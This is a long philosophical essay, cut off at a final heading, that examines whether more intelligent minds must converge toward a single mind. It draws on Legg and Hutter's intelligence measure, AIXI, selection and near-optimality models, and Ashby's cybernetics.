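# Whether minds converge as they become more intelligent

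## What the claim says and what its terms mean

The convergence claim is a thesis in the philosophy of mind. Its proponents think that a more intelligent mind can be in fewer states than a less intelligent one, that very intelligent minds therefore end up alike, and that at the highest levels of intelligence they stop being separate individuals. Parts of the idea are old. The twelfth-century philosopher Averroes held that all human beings share a single intellect.

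*The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis*, a recent informal essay by a computer scientist, makes a related claim. It starts from the philosopher Aaron Sloman's phrase "space of possible minds" and asks whether that space might be singular, at least as far as intelligence goes. The essay proposes that any system with enough computing power will develop the traits people associate with intelligence, whatever its origin or physical structure. Its main evidence is octopuses, crows and primates, which evolved very different brains along separate lines but all solve problems, use tools and communicate in ways that a human observer can follow. The essay acknowledges that language models are a weaker example because they learn from text that humans wrote.

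The essay is deliberately limited to intelligence, and minds could still differ greatly even if intelligence converged. A crow and a person, for example, might solve problems in the same way and still differ in nearly everything they perceive, want and feel.

### The argument in four premises

Nobody seems to have set out the whole route from greater intelligence to a single mind, so a full statement of the argument has to be a reconstruction. A fair one has four premises:

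1. **Standards.** A more intelligent mind meets more demanding standards of belief and action than a less intelligent one.
2. **Exclusion.** Each added demand rules out some states that a mind could otherwise be in.
3. **Limit.** When the demands reach their maximum, exactly one state remains.
4. **Identity.** Minds that share every state are no longer separate individuals.

It follows that maximally intelligent minds would be one mind.

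Simple addition shows why someone might find this persuasive. Children who have just started learning it may answer 33, 42 or 43 when asked for 17 + 26, but those who have mastered it all answer 43. Learning more arithmetic will not make their answers diverge again. The argument extends this pattern to everything a mind believes and does.

The limit premise is stated separately because it does not follow from the exclusion premise. Someone who crosses the odd numbers off a list of all the whole numbers, one at a time, can keep removing numbers forever, and all the even numbers will still remain. For exactly one state to remain, the demands of intelligence would have to rule out every other state but not that one.

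The identity premise could be true only if a mental "state" is the total internal condition of a mind at a moment, including what it perceives, believes, wants and feels. If sharing a state meant only sharing a belief, the premise would be false, because two children who share a belief about a sum are still two children.

### Three readings of "fewer states"

Even with that settled, the statement that the space of mental states shrinks as intelligence grows can mean three things.

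- On the *repertoire* reading, a single mind has fewer states open to it as it becomes more intelligent. Its repertoire is the set of mental states that it can be in at different times.
- On the *possible-minds* reading, the higher the level of intelligence, the fewer possible minds reach it. Possible minds are all the ways a mind could be built, whether or not any such mind exists.
- On the *population* reading, the minds that actually exist become more alike as they become more intelligent.

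Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. For example, two expert doctors might look at the same chest X-ray and agree that the patient has pneumonia, though they would have disagreed as students.

Suppose their training has brought them closer together, so that they now give the same answer on most films. The population reading is then true of this pair. But each can also notice and suspect hundreds of conditions that meant nothing to a student, so each repertoire has grown. Suppose also that every kind of mind able to learn medicine could reach their standard with enough practice. Then raising the required standard from student to expert excludes no kind of mind, and the possible-minds reading is false.

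In a changed version of the story, the expert standard is so hard that very few kinds of mind could ever meet it, which makes the possible-minds reading true. But the two doctors meet the standard by different methods. One reasons from the physiology of the lung, while the other compares the X-ray with thousands she remembers. After years of practice, they think less alike than they did when they shared a textbook. Their repertoires have grown, as before, and they agree about the pneumonia but little else.

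The repertoire reading can also be true on its own. Suppose long routine has narrowed both doctors. As students they went through doubts, wild guesses and changes of mind over every film. Now each glances at a film and knows what it shows, and couldn't bring back the old doubts by trying, so each has fewer states open to them than a student has. But their routines differ, so the two doctors are less alike than they used to be, and any kind of mind that can learn medicine could settle into some such routine.

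The example also shows why, when we speak of "convergence", the growing similarity between different minds, we have to say in what respect the minds are similar. Doctors who share a belief about the patient may have different values, with one caring most about a long life and the other about a comfortable one. They may also have different representations. A representation is the way a system encodes its inputs internally, and we can describe it by listing which inputs the system treats as similar. One doctor may group this film with films of other infections, and the other with films that show a shadow of the same shape. The doctors' whole states also differ, since one is hungry and the other is worrying about her son.

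### What "more intelligent" means

The argument is about minds of every kind, so it needs a definition of intelligence that applies to all of them. The familiar measure, IQ, does not. IQ was originally a child's mental age divided by their real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern testers instead fit scores to a bell curve with an average of 100. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) defend such tests as stable and as good predictors of academic performance, but point out that an IQ is always relative to a larger group. It ranks humans against each other, and gives no sensible way to place a mind that is far outside the human range or has quite different senses. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) criticizes journalists for similar reasons for judging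 AI systems by IQ tests and college entrance exams.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They based this on what psychologists' definitions had in common. Most of those describe an individual who deals with an environment, succeeds or fails at something there, and has to learn because the environment is partly unknown. Legg and Hutter do not specify the goals or list the abilities needed to achieve them. Reasoning, planning and memory all help, but they regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and a mind might get the same effect from capacities that humans lack.

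Chen notes that no definition of intelligence is generally accepted, and prefers one that combines predicting the future with benefiting from the predictions. Legg and Hutter's definition is useful here because it comes with a formula that has a maximum, so the limit premise refers to something definite.

The formula treats a mind as an agent that takes turns with an environment. The environment supplies an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two coins, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess "one". If they are heavily biased, "none" or "two" may be a better guess, but the player can learn this only by watching how the coins land.

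"Always guess one" is an example of a *policy*, the rule that fixes what an agent does, given everything it has observed so far. "Count the heads and switch if the coins look biased" is another. Legg and Hutter write a policy as π and define its intelligence, Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), as follows:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here μ is one environment, and V is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect there. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The factor in front of V is a weight that halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. The sum runs over E, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The formula defines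 an agent's intelligence as how well it does across all these environments, with the simplest ones counting most.

An agent therefore scores high by doing well across many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is one rather complex environment among countless others and Deep Blue can do nothing in the rest. Legg and Hutter compare it with an agent that only keeps a table of which action has earned the best reward after each observation. This agent is very poor at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in almost every environment.

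Two agents can get the same score on Legg and Hutter's measure by doing well in different environments. A policy maps histories to actions, and Legg and Hutter place no limits on the agent's internal workings. So if someone proved that the most intelligent agents all have the same score, they would need a further argument to show that these agents share a policy, and another to show that they share a mental state.

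### Priors and AIXI

The weights in the formula also serve as a *prior*, the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns before seeing the evidence. Reasoners need one because evidence alone rarely settles a question. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. But Legg and Hutter give a formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, that yields the same four numbers and then 58. Only a preference for simpler hypotheses favours 10, and their prior includes that preference. More observations would eliminate one candidate or the other, and in general evidence shortens the list of surviving hypotheses. Some of the intuition behind the exclusion premise may come from this. But these are hypotheses about the world, and whether a mind with fewer of them also has fewer states of its own is a separate question.

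AIXI, an agent Hutter had devised some years earlier, attains the highest possible value on Legg and Hutter's measure. At every step, AIXI uses its prior and its history so far to work out how probable each computable environment is. It then takes the action with the greatest expected reward across all possible futures. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment, but programs can approximate it.

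AIXI does not collect the most reward in every environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, states the exact sense in which it is optimal. Another agent may collect more reward in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments, weighted by the prior. Legg and Hutter's earlier paper illustrates the difference with an example. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Whoever answers "Yes" gets the note. After twelve rounds "Yes" is clearly the intelligent answer, but in the thirteenth the man will shoot anyone who gives it. A less intelligent person who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer on this definition, because it is the one that a person could expect to work.

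AIXI is attractive to defenders of the convergence claim, but its definition does not specify a unique policy. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of the theory, presents AIXI as having no adjustable parameters, which suggests one ideal that every improving mind approaches. However, *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that several policies can tie for the highest value.

The prior matters as well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts Leike and Hutter's example of a "dogmatic prior", in which an agent starts out strongly convinced that it will get zero reward forever if it ever departs from some arbitrary policy. Because the agent maximises expected reward, as AIXI does, it may never depart from the policy and so never learn that its belief is false.

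An agent's beliefs also depend on its history. Two agents that both followed AIXI, a rule for learning and acting, would hold different beliefs if they had seen different things.

### Where each premise meets its test

On Legg and Hutter's definition, more intelligent agents get better results, so the standards premise is close to a truism about action. It is less obvious that there is one standard of belief for all of them to meet, or any standard for what to want. This leaves open whether ideal reasoners would hold the same beliefs and whether more intelligent minds would share the same values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects convergence on values in his well-known orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake.

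Depending on which of the readings above is used, the exclusion premise can mean either that a higher standard of performance leaves fewer possible minds or that a more intelligent mind has fewer states of its own. The arguments for these two claims are different.

The limit premise makes beliefs and values relevant again, because a single remaining state would have to contain a single set of each. Researchers can also compare the representations inside artificial neural networks to check whether the networks become more alike as they improve. Competition is another test, since it might leave one kind of mind or many. Both tests are most directly relevant to the population reading.

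The remaining premise, the identity premise, depends on a distinction between two senses of "the same". Two new coins from one mint may be exactly alike, which philosophers call *qualitative identity*, but they are still two coins, and someone who spends one still has the other. *Numerical identity* is being one and the same thing, as the coin in a pocket now is the coin that went in this morning. Genewein and colleagues point out that engineers can copy a digital system perfectly, including its memory, and run many copies with the same code and past. These copies are qualitatively identical at the moment of copying. If they have minds, someone who accepts the identity premise must say that there is only one mind for as long as they match, however many machines are running.

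## Does a higher standard of performance leave fewer possible minds?

If the exclusion premise is about possible minds, part of it is true by definition. A mind that meets a high standard also meets every lower one, so raising the standard never adds minds. It might exclude most of them, a handful or none, and the argument for convergence depends on how many remain at the highest standards.

### The case for variety

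Sloman introduced the phrase "space of possible minds" in a 1984 paper. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, takes the space to include minds that evolved on Earth, any extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but didn't, and every kind of AI that people might build. Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for one boundary between things with minds and things without, and to compare systems by what each can and can't do. In passages from the 1984 paper that Ball (2022) quotes in *The Book of Minds*, he predicted that these comparisons would reveal a space with "not two but many extremes". If minds lay along a single line from dull to brilliant, the brilliant ones might all meet at one end, but Sloman's space has no single end where they would meet.

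*What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (Sloman, 1996) bears more directly on the exclusion premise. Sloman distinguishes "design space", the possible ways to build a system that behaves, from "niche space", the possible sets of requirements that such a system might have to meet. He says that more than one design will generally meet a given set of requirements.

His evidence, the diversity of living things, is weaker than it looks. A hawk and a bat both catch prey in the air, but the hawk hunts by day and the bat by night, so they don't face the same requirements. Computer programs are a better example. One program sorts a list of names by repeatedly picking out the earliest name that remains. Another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Both always produce the same sorted list. If the program must also be fast on very long lists, the first one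 fails, but several quite different methods remain.

The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay by Kevin Kelly, gives a reason to expect variety even among very capable minds. Kelly thinks intelligence is a bundle of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, rather than a single quantity like loudness. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is poor at most other things. Kelly also thinks every design involves trade-offs, so no mind could be best at everything. He therefore expects new minds to differ in many ways, and lists more than twenty kinds, including a slow mind with an enormous memory and a global mind made up of millions of dim ones.

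Minds with different strengths can still be ranked on a single scale. A school can rank pupils by their total marks even if one is good at French and another at physics, and Legg and Hutter's formula similarly combines an agent's results in all environments into one number. But pupils with the same total can have very different marks in individual subjects, unless that total is close to full marks.

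Suppose a pupil is marked from 0 to 10 in each of ten subjects. There are about a billion ways to get a total of 50, because the pupil can make up for a low mark in one subject with a high mark in another. There are only ten ways to get 99 and one way to get 100, so in this case a higher standard does leave fewer possibilities.

The trade-offs are therefore the most important part of Kelly's case. Suppose pupils only have time to earn 70 marks in all, and can divide those marks among the subjects as they like. Nobody can get 100, and about 144 million different sets of marks add up to 70. The best pupils may then have very little in common.

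Only evidence can show how strict the trade-offs are for minds. Kelly holds that a general-purpose mind can't match specialists at their own tasks. His claim is less convincing now than when he wrote it, because a single language model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, which used to take separate systems. Still, any physical mind has limited time, memory and energy, and it can't use the same resources for two tasks at once.

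### The size of the space

Other arguments for variety rely only on the number of possible minds. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as software and proves that there are infinitely many. Even if we count only minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits, there are 2 to the power of a trillion possible specifications. Humans all have the same basic kind of brain and would occupy a tiny part of this space. Some people conclude that we should distrust any statement about all minds, since it has so many chances to be false.

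The caution is sensible, because people easily mistake human habits for features of minds in general. But a large number of cases doesn't make a general statement false. For example, there are infinitely many primes greater than 2, and all of them are odd.

The number of possible minds doesn't show how many of them would meet a high standard of performance. A six-digit combination lock has a million settings, but only one opens it. By contrast, there are many ways to direct a stranger to the station, and many of them will get her there. Defenders of convergence think intelligence is like the lock, so pointing out that many minds are possible doesn't answer them.

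### What selection removes

A simple mathematical model shows what happens to a varied population when performance is all that counts. It starts with a set of policies, each with a fixed score S. After selection, the share p of the population that follows a policy π is

$$p(\pi) = \frac{e^{\beta S(\pi)}}{Z}$$

Here β is the strength of selection, and Z is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. When β is zero, all policies have equal shares. As β grows, a given difference in score has a larger effect on the shares.

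A plain count of policies isn't much use here, because even a very poor policy keeps some tiny share. A better measure is the effective number of policies, the exponential of the entropy:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{\pi} p(\pi)\ln p(\pi)\Big)$$

The effective number of policies is 10 when ten policies have equal shares of the population, and barely above 1 when one of them has nearly all of it.

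Take three policies: A and B, which both score 1.0, and C, which scores 0.9.

| Strength of selection (β) | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average score | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.967 | 3 |
| 10 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.984 | about 2.77 |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 0.002% | almost 1 | about 2.00 |

Stronger selection raises the average score and reduces variety, as we would expect from the exclusion premise. It removes C, but A and B both remain, tied, however strong selection becomes, because policies with the same score always have the same share.

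If B scores 0.999 instead of 1.0, the tie is no longer exact, and the result depends on β. At β = 100 the effective number is still about 2.00, but at β = 10,000 B has almost disappeared and the effective number is about 1.00. In this model, a policy slightly worse than the best lasts only while selection is too weak for the difference to matter.

One limit of the model is that β describes the pressure on a population, not the intelligence of its members. Another is that the model gives each policy a fixed score. In many contests, a policy's success depends on the other policies present, which can allow several to coexist.

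### Tied optima

If only exact ties last under unlimited selection, it matters whether any exist. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe games, where the aim is to win or, failing that, to draw. Nobody there could behave more intelligently than a player with an optimal strategy, and Hutter notes that there are many such strategies. For example, a perfect player can open in the centre, in a corner or on a side, because all of these openings lead to a draw against a perfect opponent.

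A more demanding standard would break some of these ties. Suppose a player also gets credit for an opening that a careless opponent is likely to answer badly. After a corner opening, only one of the opponent's eight possible replies avoids a forced loss. After an opening in the centre or on a side, four do. A corner is now the best opening. But the board is symmetrical, so no rule about winning and losing could separate the four corners.

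Someone might object that ties of this kind are rare outside simple games, because in a complicated world two choices nearly always differ at least slightly in the time or energy they take. The objection is stronger for Legg and Hutter's measure, which covers so many environments that any difference in behaviour will affect the reward in some of them. Two policies that behave differently will then tie only if their gains and losses across environments balance exactly.

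### Differences that do not affect the score

The objection doesn't work for differences inside an agent. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't depend on an agent's internal workings, so two agents with the same policy get the same score, however high that score is.

Two tic-tac-toe players could always make the same moves but choose them in different ways. Before each move, one works out how the game could continue, while the other looks up the position in a table with a few thousand entries. No series of games would reveal the difference, but only the first player anticipates what its opponent might do.

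Physical limits reduce this kind of variety. Hutter points out that searching every line of a chess game to the end would give perfect play but would take more computation than is possible in our universe. A complete table of positions would also be far too large. A good chess player, human or machine, therefore has to judge positions without following every line to the end, and there are fewer ways to do that well than to play perfect tic-tac-toe. So if the standard includes speed or efficiency, some differences inside an agent affect its score.

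Many of the possible minds that remain also differ only in trivial ways. An artificial neural network consists of simple units in layers, with connections of different strengths between them. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but nobody would call the results different kinds of mind. One could just as easily make endless "new" minds by attaching different files of random digits that the mind never reads.

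The convergence claim is about mental states, so a difference should count only if it affects what a mind perceives, believes, wants or feels. Swapped units and unread files don't affect any of these. The difference between the two tic-tac-toe players does, if they have minds at all, because one has expectations that the other lacks.

### The near-optimal set

Real minds don't have to be perfect, so we also need to know how many policies are close to the best. We can picture policies as places on a hill, with better policies higher up. Someone at the top who is willing to go down by at most one metre can take only a few steps down a steep side, but she can walk a long way along a nearly level ridge.

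The same thing happens around a smooth peak in the score. If a policy differs from the best one by a distance x in some direction, its score is lower by about ½λx², where λ is the curvature in that direction. A policy therefore stays within a margin ε of the best score as long as

$$|x| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda}}$$

With a margin of 0.01 and a curvature of 2, policies can differ from the best one by up to 0.1. With a curvature of 0.0002, they can differ by up to 10. Making the margin a hundred times smaller divides both distances by ten, because the distance is proportional to the square root of the margin.

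The limit premise is strongest when the score has a single peak and falls away in every direction. Narrowing the margin then brings all the remaining policies closer together, until only one is left. This doesn't happen if the score is completely level in some direction, since a policy can then change without any loss, or if there is a second peak of the same height.

Machine learning researchers have studied near-optimal sets in real data. They call them Rashomon sets, after the Kurosawa film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman chose the name because many different models often describe the same data about equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the set as all models whose error on the training data is within ε of the lowest error. In an example from *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), a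 researcher accepts any model within 1% of the best accuracy, so ε is 0.01.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) points out that a set of good models can include models from around separate peaks in performance, so two models can be equally good without a series of good models connecting them.

### Share and number

Two people who disagree about how many minds a high standard leaves may both be right if one means the share of possible minds and the other means the number. Suppose building a mind involves n yes-or-no choices, so there are 2ⁿ possible designs. Suppose also that a standard of performance imposes k independent constraints, each ruling out half of the remaining designs. Then 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ designs meet the standard. If k is large and n is much larger, that is a small share of the possible designs but still a large number.

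With 20 choices and 10 constraints, 1,024 designs remain out of about a million, or roughly one in a thousand. With 60 choices and 30 constraints, about a billion designs remain, or roughly one in a billion. The second case leaves about a million times more designs, even though their share of the total is about a million times smaller.

The number grows in this example because there are more choices as well as more constraints. If there were always 20 choices, ten further constraints would leave a single design. It isn't obvious which version fits intelligence better. The space of all possible minds doesn't grow, which favours the version with a fixed number of choices. But if only complex minds can meet a high standard, those minds will have more parts, and building them will involve more choices.

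Even then, the number of designs would fall if each new choice brought more than one new constraint. This could happen if the parts of a mind had to fit each other closely. A mind with 20 parts has 190 possible pairs of parts, and a mind with 60 has 1,770. If one pair in ten imposed a constraint, the smaller mind would have 19 constraints on 20 choices, and the larger would have 177 on 60. Probably no design would satisfy all 177, and the best would be the one that came closest.

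A higher standard could also leave fewer possible minds if it required them to master more tasks, and each new task settled several choices that the earlier ones had left open. The multitask scaling hypothesis, from research on neural networks, is an argument of this kind about representations. But the tasks have to impose independent constraints. A child who can add prices doesn't need another ability to add distances, so requiring both rules out no more minds than requiring one.

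In experiments with simple models, the share of models that were near-optimal fell, but their number did not. Semenova and colleagues fitted increasingly complex models to each of 52 data sets. Some were decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions, and others were polynomials. In every data set, the lowest error fell at first as the researchers allowed more complex models, then levelled off, and from that point on near-optimal models made up a shrinking share of all the models considered.

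However, the collection of trees with at most four questions in a row includes every tree with at most three. As long as the lowest error stays the same, every near-optimal model in the smaller collection is still near-optimal in the larger one. The number of near-optimal models therefore can't go down, and their share of the collection falls only because the total number of models grows faster.

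*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the number of models that meet a given standard of performance. It considers models that predict a yes-or-no outcome for each of N people, such as whether they will repay a loan, and counts two models as the same if all their predictions agree. There are 2ᴺ possible models, and the best one always predicts the more probable outcome.

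An invented example shows how the number can grow while the share shrinks. Suppose a tenth of the applicants have a 51% chance of repaying and the others have a 99% chance. The best model predicts that everyone will repay. On average, a model loses 0.02 correct predictions for each 51% applicant it predicts will default, and 0.98 for each 99% applicant.

If the margin is 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, a near-optimal model for 100 people can make up to 0.2 fewer correct predictions, on average, than the best model. It can predict either outcome for each of the ten doubtful applicants but must agree with the best model about the other 90, so there are 1,024 near-optimal models. With 200 people, there are 20 doubtful applicants and about a million near-optimal models, but their share of all models falls from less than one in 10²⁷ to less than one in 10⁵⁴.

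Dai and colleagues found that the number of near-optimal models rises very quickly as the margin widens. They also show that the average near-optimal model is about as inaccurate as the margin allows when the data set is large and the margin is small. With no margin, only the best model would remain, unless some applicants had exactly even chances. The count includes many models that no ordinary learning method would find, so it is an upper limit on the variety of predictions. It leaves out differences in how models reach the same predictions.

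### The upper bound of intelligence

Hutter comes closest to the convergence claim when he discusses whether intelligence has a maximum. He writes that if it does, agents that have reached it can differ only in speed and in the information they have to process. He gives perfect chess as an example.

This is convincing as a statement about ability. If two agents both play perfect chess, neither plays better than the other. But they may choose different moves when several are equally good, as Hutter's own remark about tic-tac-toe implies. They may also choose the same moves for different reasons.

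Physical agents can only approximate AIXI, so none will reach the maximum anyway. That would allow the variety found in a near-optimal set, unless very small differences in score had large consequences. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage could decide which of them survive. In the selection model this would be a very high β, which leaves only exact ties. Hutter expects competition and growing computing power to produce a society of agents that differ from AIXI only because their computing power is limited.

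Even those agents could vary, because the definition of AIXI doesn't fix a single policy. The two differences that Hutter allows, in speed and experience, are also substantial. One agent could think a thousand times faster than another. An agent that has spent its existence studying the deep sea will remember and believe very different things from one that has run a hospital, even if neither could have made better use of what it observed.

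## Does a more intelligent mind have fewer states of its own?

On the repertoire reading, a single mind has fewer states open to it as it becomes more intelligent. Experts can give this impression because their results vary less. A learner driver stalls, swerves and brakes too late, while an experienced driver reliably keeps the car in its lane. But the experienced driver's eyes, hands and thoughts may have to change constantly to keep it there.

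### Requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist Ross Ashby turned this observation into a theorem about regulators. A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity within acceptable limits despite disturbances, as a thermostat does for the temperature of a water bath and a cyclist for the angle of a bicycle.

Suppose a faulty clock gains a whole number of minutes every night, from 1 to 12. Each morning its owner hears the correct time on the radio, but the clock's mechanism is stiff and she can turn it back only by 0, 4 or 8 minutes. She leaves it alone after a gain of 1 to 4 minutes, turns it back by 4 after a gain of 5 to 8, and by 8 after a gain of 9 to 12. The clock is then 1, 2, 3 or 4 minutes fast, so she has reduced twelve possible disturbances to four possible outcomes.

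No plan could reduce them further. If she makes the same response to two different gains, the clock ends up wrong by two different amounts. Each response can therefore produce a particular outcome after only one of the twelve gains, and three responses can produce it after at most three. Twelve gains must then lead to at least four outcomes. In general,

$$\text{number of outcomes} \ge \frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}$$

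To get the same outcome every morning, she needs twelve responses, one for each gain. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and summarized it as "variety can destroy variety".

The law describes responses, which are actions, but it also has a consequence for states. A regulator that reliably picks the right one of twelve responses must be in at least twelve different states at different times, because a single state can't lead it to turn the clock back by 5 minutes on one day and by 9 on another. To keep a clock always right, its owner has to be able to think "five minutes fast", "nine minutes fast" and so on. Her states vary more as she gets better at keeping the clock accurate.

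An agent that does well across a wide range of environments usually has to deal with more kinds of disturbance than one that copes with only a few, so more intelligent agents will usually need more states.

The law applies only if the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different outcomes. Ashby describes a butler who doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. One drinks only sherry or wine, another only gin or brandy, and the third only red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler has whisky, gin and sherry. The gin and sherry are enough to please any of the guests, because sherry suits both the first and the third.

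Ashby extended the law to cover such cases. If each response can turn up to k disturbances into the same outcome, the minimum number of outcomes is divided by k. For example, if the clock has a mark only every two minutes, nobody can tell a clock that is 1 minute fast from one that is 2 minutes fast, or 3 from 4. Then k is 2, and three responses are enough to reduce the twelve gains to two visible outcomes.

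A passive defence can do even more. A tortoise's shell makes many different bites and blows harmless, so the tortoise doesn't need a separate response to each. A fencer without armour has to watch her opponent and parry each attack differently. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online encyclopedia entry, calls the shell's contribution "buffering" and subtracts it from the variety the regulator has to handle. An agent behind thick walls with a full larder could therefore manage with few states. But walls and larders make the agent's environment easier without making the agent any better at coping with a hard one.

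Ashby's examples also suggest why the repertoire reading is tempting. He imagines choosing between two water baths by comparing a day's record of their temperatures. The better bath is the one whose record shows no sign of the cold draughts it was exposed to. Similarly, he says, a skilled provider's family may live through hard times without noticing anything unusual. Someone who watched only the family would think the year had been uneventful.

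Some of the outcomes a regulator controls are inside it. Ashby's examples include a fencer's blood volume and the condition of a hunter's liver. A mind also tries to keep some of its inner conditions within limits, and a capable one will seldom be starving, terrified or in pain. A defender of the repertoire reading might fairly point this out, but a mind that is seldom in those states can still enter them, just as a fencer who has never lost a duel can still feel pain.

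Another possible reply is that understanding replaces many rules with one. This reduces what a mind has to store, but not the number of states it passes through when it applies the rule. A beginner with the faulty clock might memorise a list of twelve instructions, while someone who understands subtraction needs only "turn it back by as much as it gained". She still has to register a gain of 5 minutes on one morning and 9 on another. She may even have more states than the beginner, because her rule also works for a gain of 13 minutes, which the list doesn't cover.

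### Fewer states in any one situation

Ashby gives a second version of the law that shows what is right about the repertoire reading. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If twelve things are equally likely, the entropy is the base-2 logarithm of 12, or about 3.58 bits. If one thing is certain, the entropy is zero. Under the same kind of condition as before,

$$H(E) \ge H(D) - \big[H(R) - H_D(R)\big]$$

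Here H(D), H(R) and H(E) are the entropies of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes. H_D(R) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once we know the disturbance. The expression in square brackets is therefore the part of the regulator's variety that depends on the disturbance. The rest is noise, which does not make the outcomes more uniform.

Suppose two people look after identical clocks that gain from 1 to 12 minutes, each whole number equally often, and both can turn their clocks back by any of those amounts. The first person ignores the time on the radio and guesses. The second turns her clock back by exactly what it gained, so it is always right. Both people's responses have an entropy of 3.58 bits. None of the second person's entropy is noise, but all of the first person's is, so the first clock's error remains at least as uncertain as its gain was.

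Over a year, both people make all twelve responses. But on a morning when the clock has gained 5 minutes, the guesser might make any of the twelve, while the competent owner will make only one. So a more competent mind has fewer states open to it in a given situation. But a repertoire covers all situations, and it can grow even as the number of states for each situation falls.

Shaw (2026), in *Polyphonic Intelligence*, questions even the narrower claim. He argues that theories of intelligence too readily assume that a good mind settles on one explanation or plan, although brains often keep several going at once. He thinks this helps when evidence fits more than one explanation or when circumstances change, because a mind that has discarded the alternatives can't return to them quickly. He supports the idea with a mathematical framework and small demonstrations, which show that a system could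 work this way but not that the most intelligent ones do.

A mind that considers several explanations at once is still in only one state. But being able to keep several explanations open can increase the number of states it could be in. For example, a mind that can only accept or reject the idea that a patient has pneumonia has two possible attitudes toward it, while one that can hold the idea with a confidence of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% has eleven.

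AIXI needs far more states, because its next action depends on its whole history. After twenty yes-or-no observations there are about a million possible histories, and after forty there are about a trillion. AIXI needs different states for any two histories that could ever require different actions. Under the limit premise, a maximally intelligent mind would have only one state left, but AIXI needs more memory the longer it runs.

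### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must be a Model of that System". *Requisite Complexity* connects their article with current research on complex systems, which Crutchfield sees as a revival of mid-twentieth-century cybernetics. People often take Ashby and Conant's title to mean that any mind that can control part of the world must contain a picture of it. If so, minds that control the same world well might all contain the same picture.

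The theorem itself shows only that a good regulator of the simplest kind makes one definite response to each state of the system, so its response is a function of the system's state. A regulator is good in this sense if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible, and it is of the simplest kind if its responses don't vary needlessly.

The proof has two steps. First, suppose that in some state of the system, a regulator alternates between two responses that lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. For example, if two outcomes have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the entropy is about 0.97 bits, and shifting 10 percentage points from the less likely outcome to the more likely one reduces it to about 0.88. A regulator that mixes responses with different outcomes therefore isn't as good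 as it could be. The second step deals with mixed responses that lead to the same outcome. This mixing doesn't change the entropy, but a regulator that always made the same response would be simpler.

The usual criticism is that a function from states to responses is much less than most people mean by a model. The clock owner's list of twelve instructions would count. So would a device that responds the same way in every state, as a tortoise's shell does to every predator, as long as no other device did better. The theorem also leaves out how a regulator finds out what state the system is in. A mind that sees only part of its surroundings has to remember and infer, and an inner picture would be most useful for that.

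The definition of "good" is also narrow. In his earlier book, Ashby says that a thermostat has to keep the temperature within close limits and keep it in the range that people want. Low entropy requires only the first of these. By this measure, a thermostat that holds a baby's bath at exactly 90°C is as good as one that holds it at 37°C.

The theorem may still support a limited convergence. If only one response works in each state of a system, all perfect regulators of that system must respond in the same way. For example, any two people who keep the faulty clock exactly right will turn it back 5 minutes after it gains 5. They follow the same policy, but each needs twelve states to carry it out. So minds can become more alike as they improve without having fewer states.

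Perfect regulators can still differ, for the same reasons as perfect tic-tac-toe players. When several responses work, they can choose different ones. Ashby's third guest would be happy with brandy or sherry, so two butlers with fuller cellars could serve him different drinks. Regulators that make the same responses can also differ inside. Ashby's example is a heavy wheel on a spring and an electrical circuit that an engineer has adjusted to match it. If both start from rest and receive the same inputs, their dials always show the same readings.

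### When an agent stops learning

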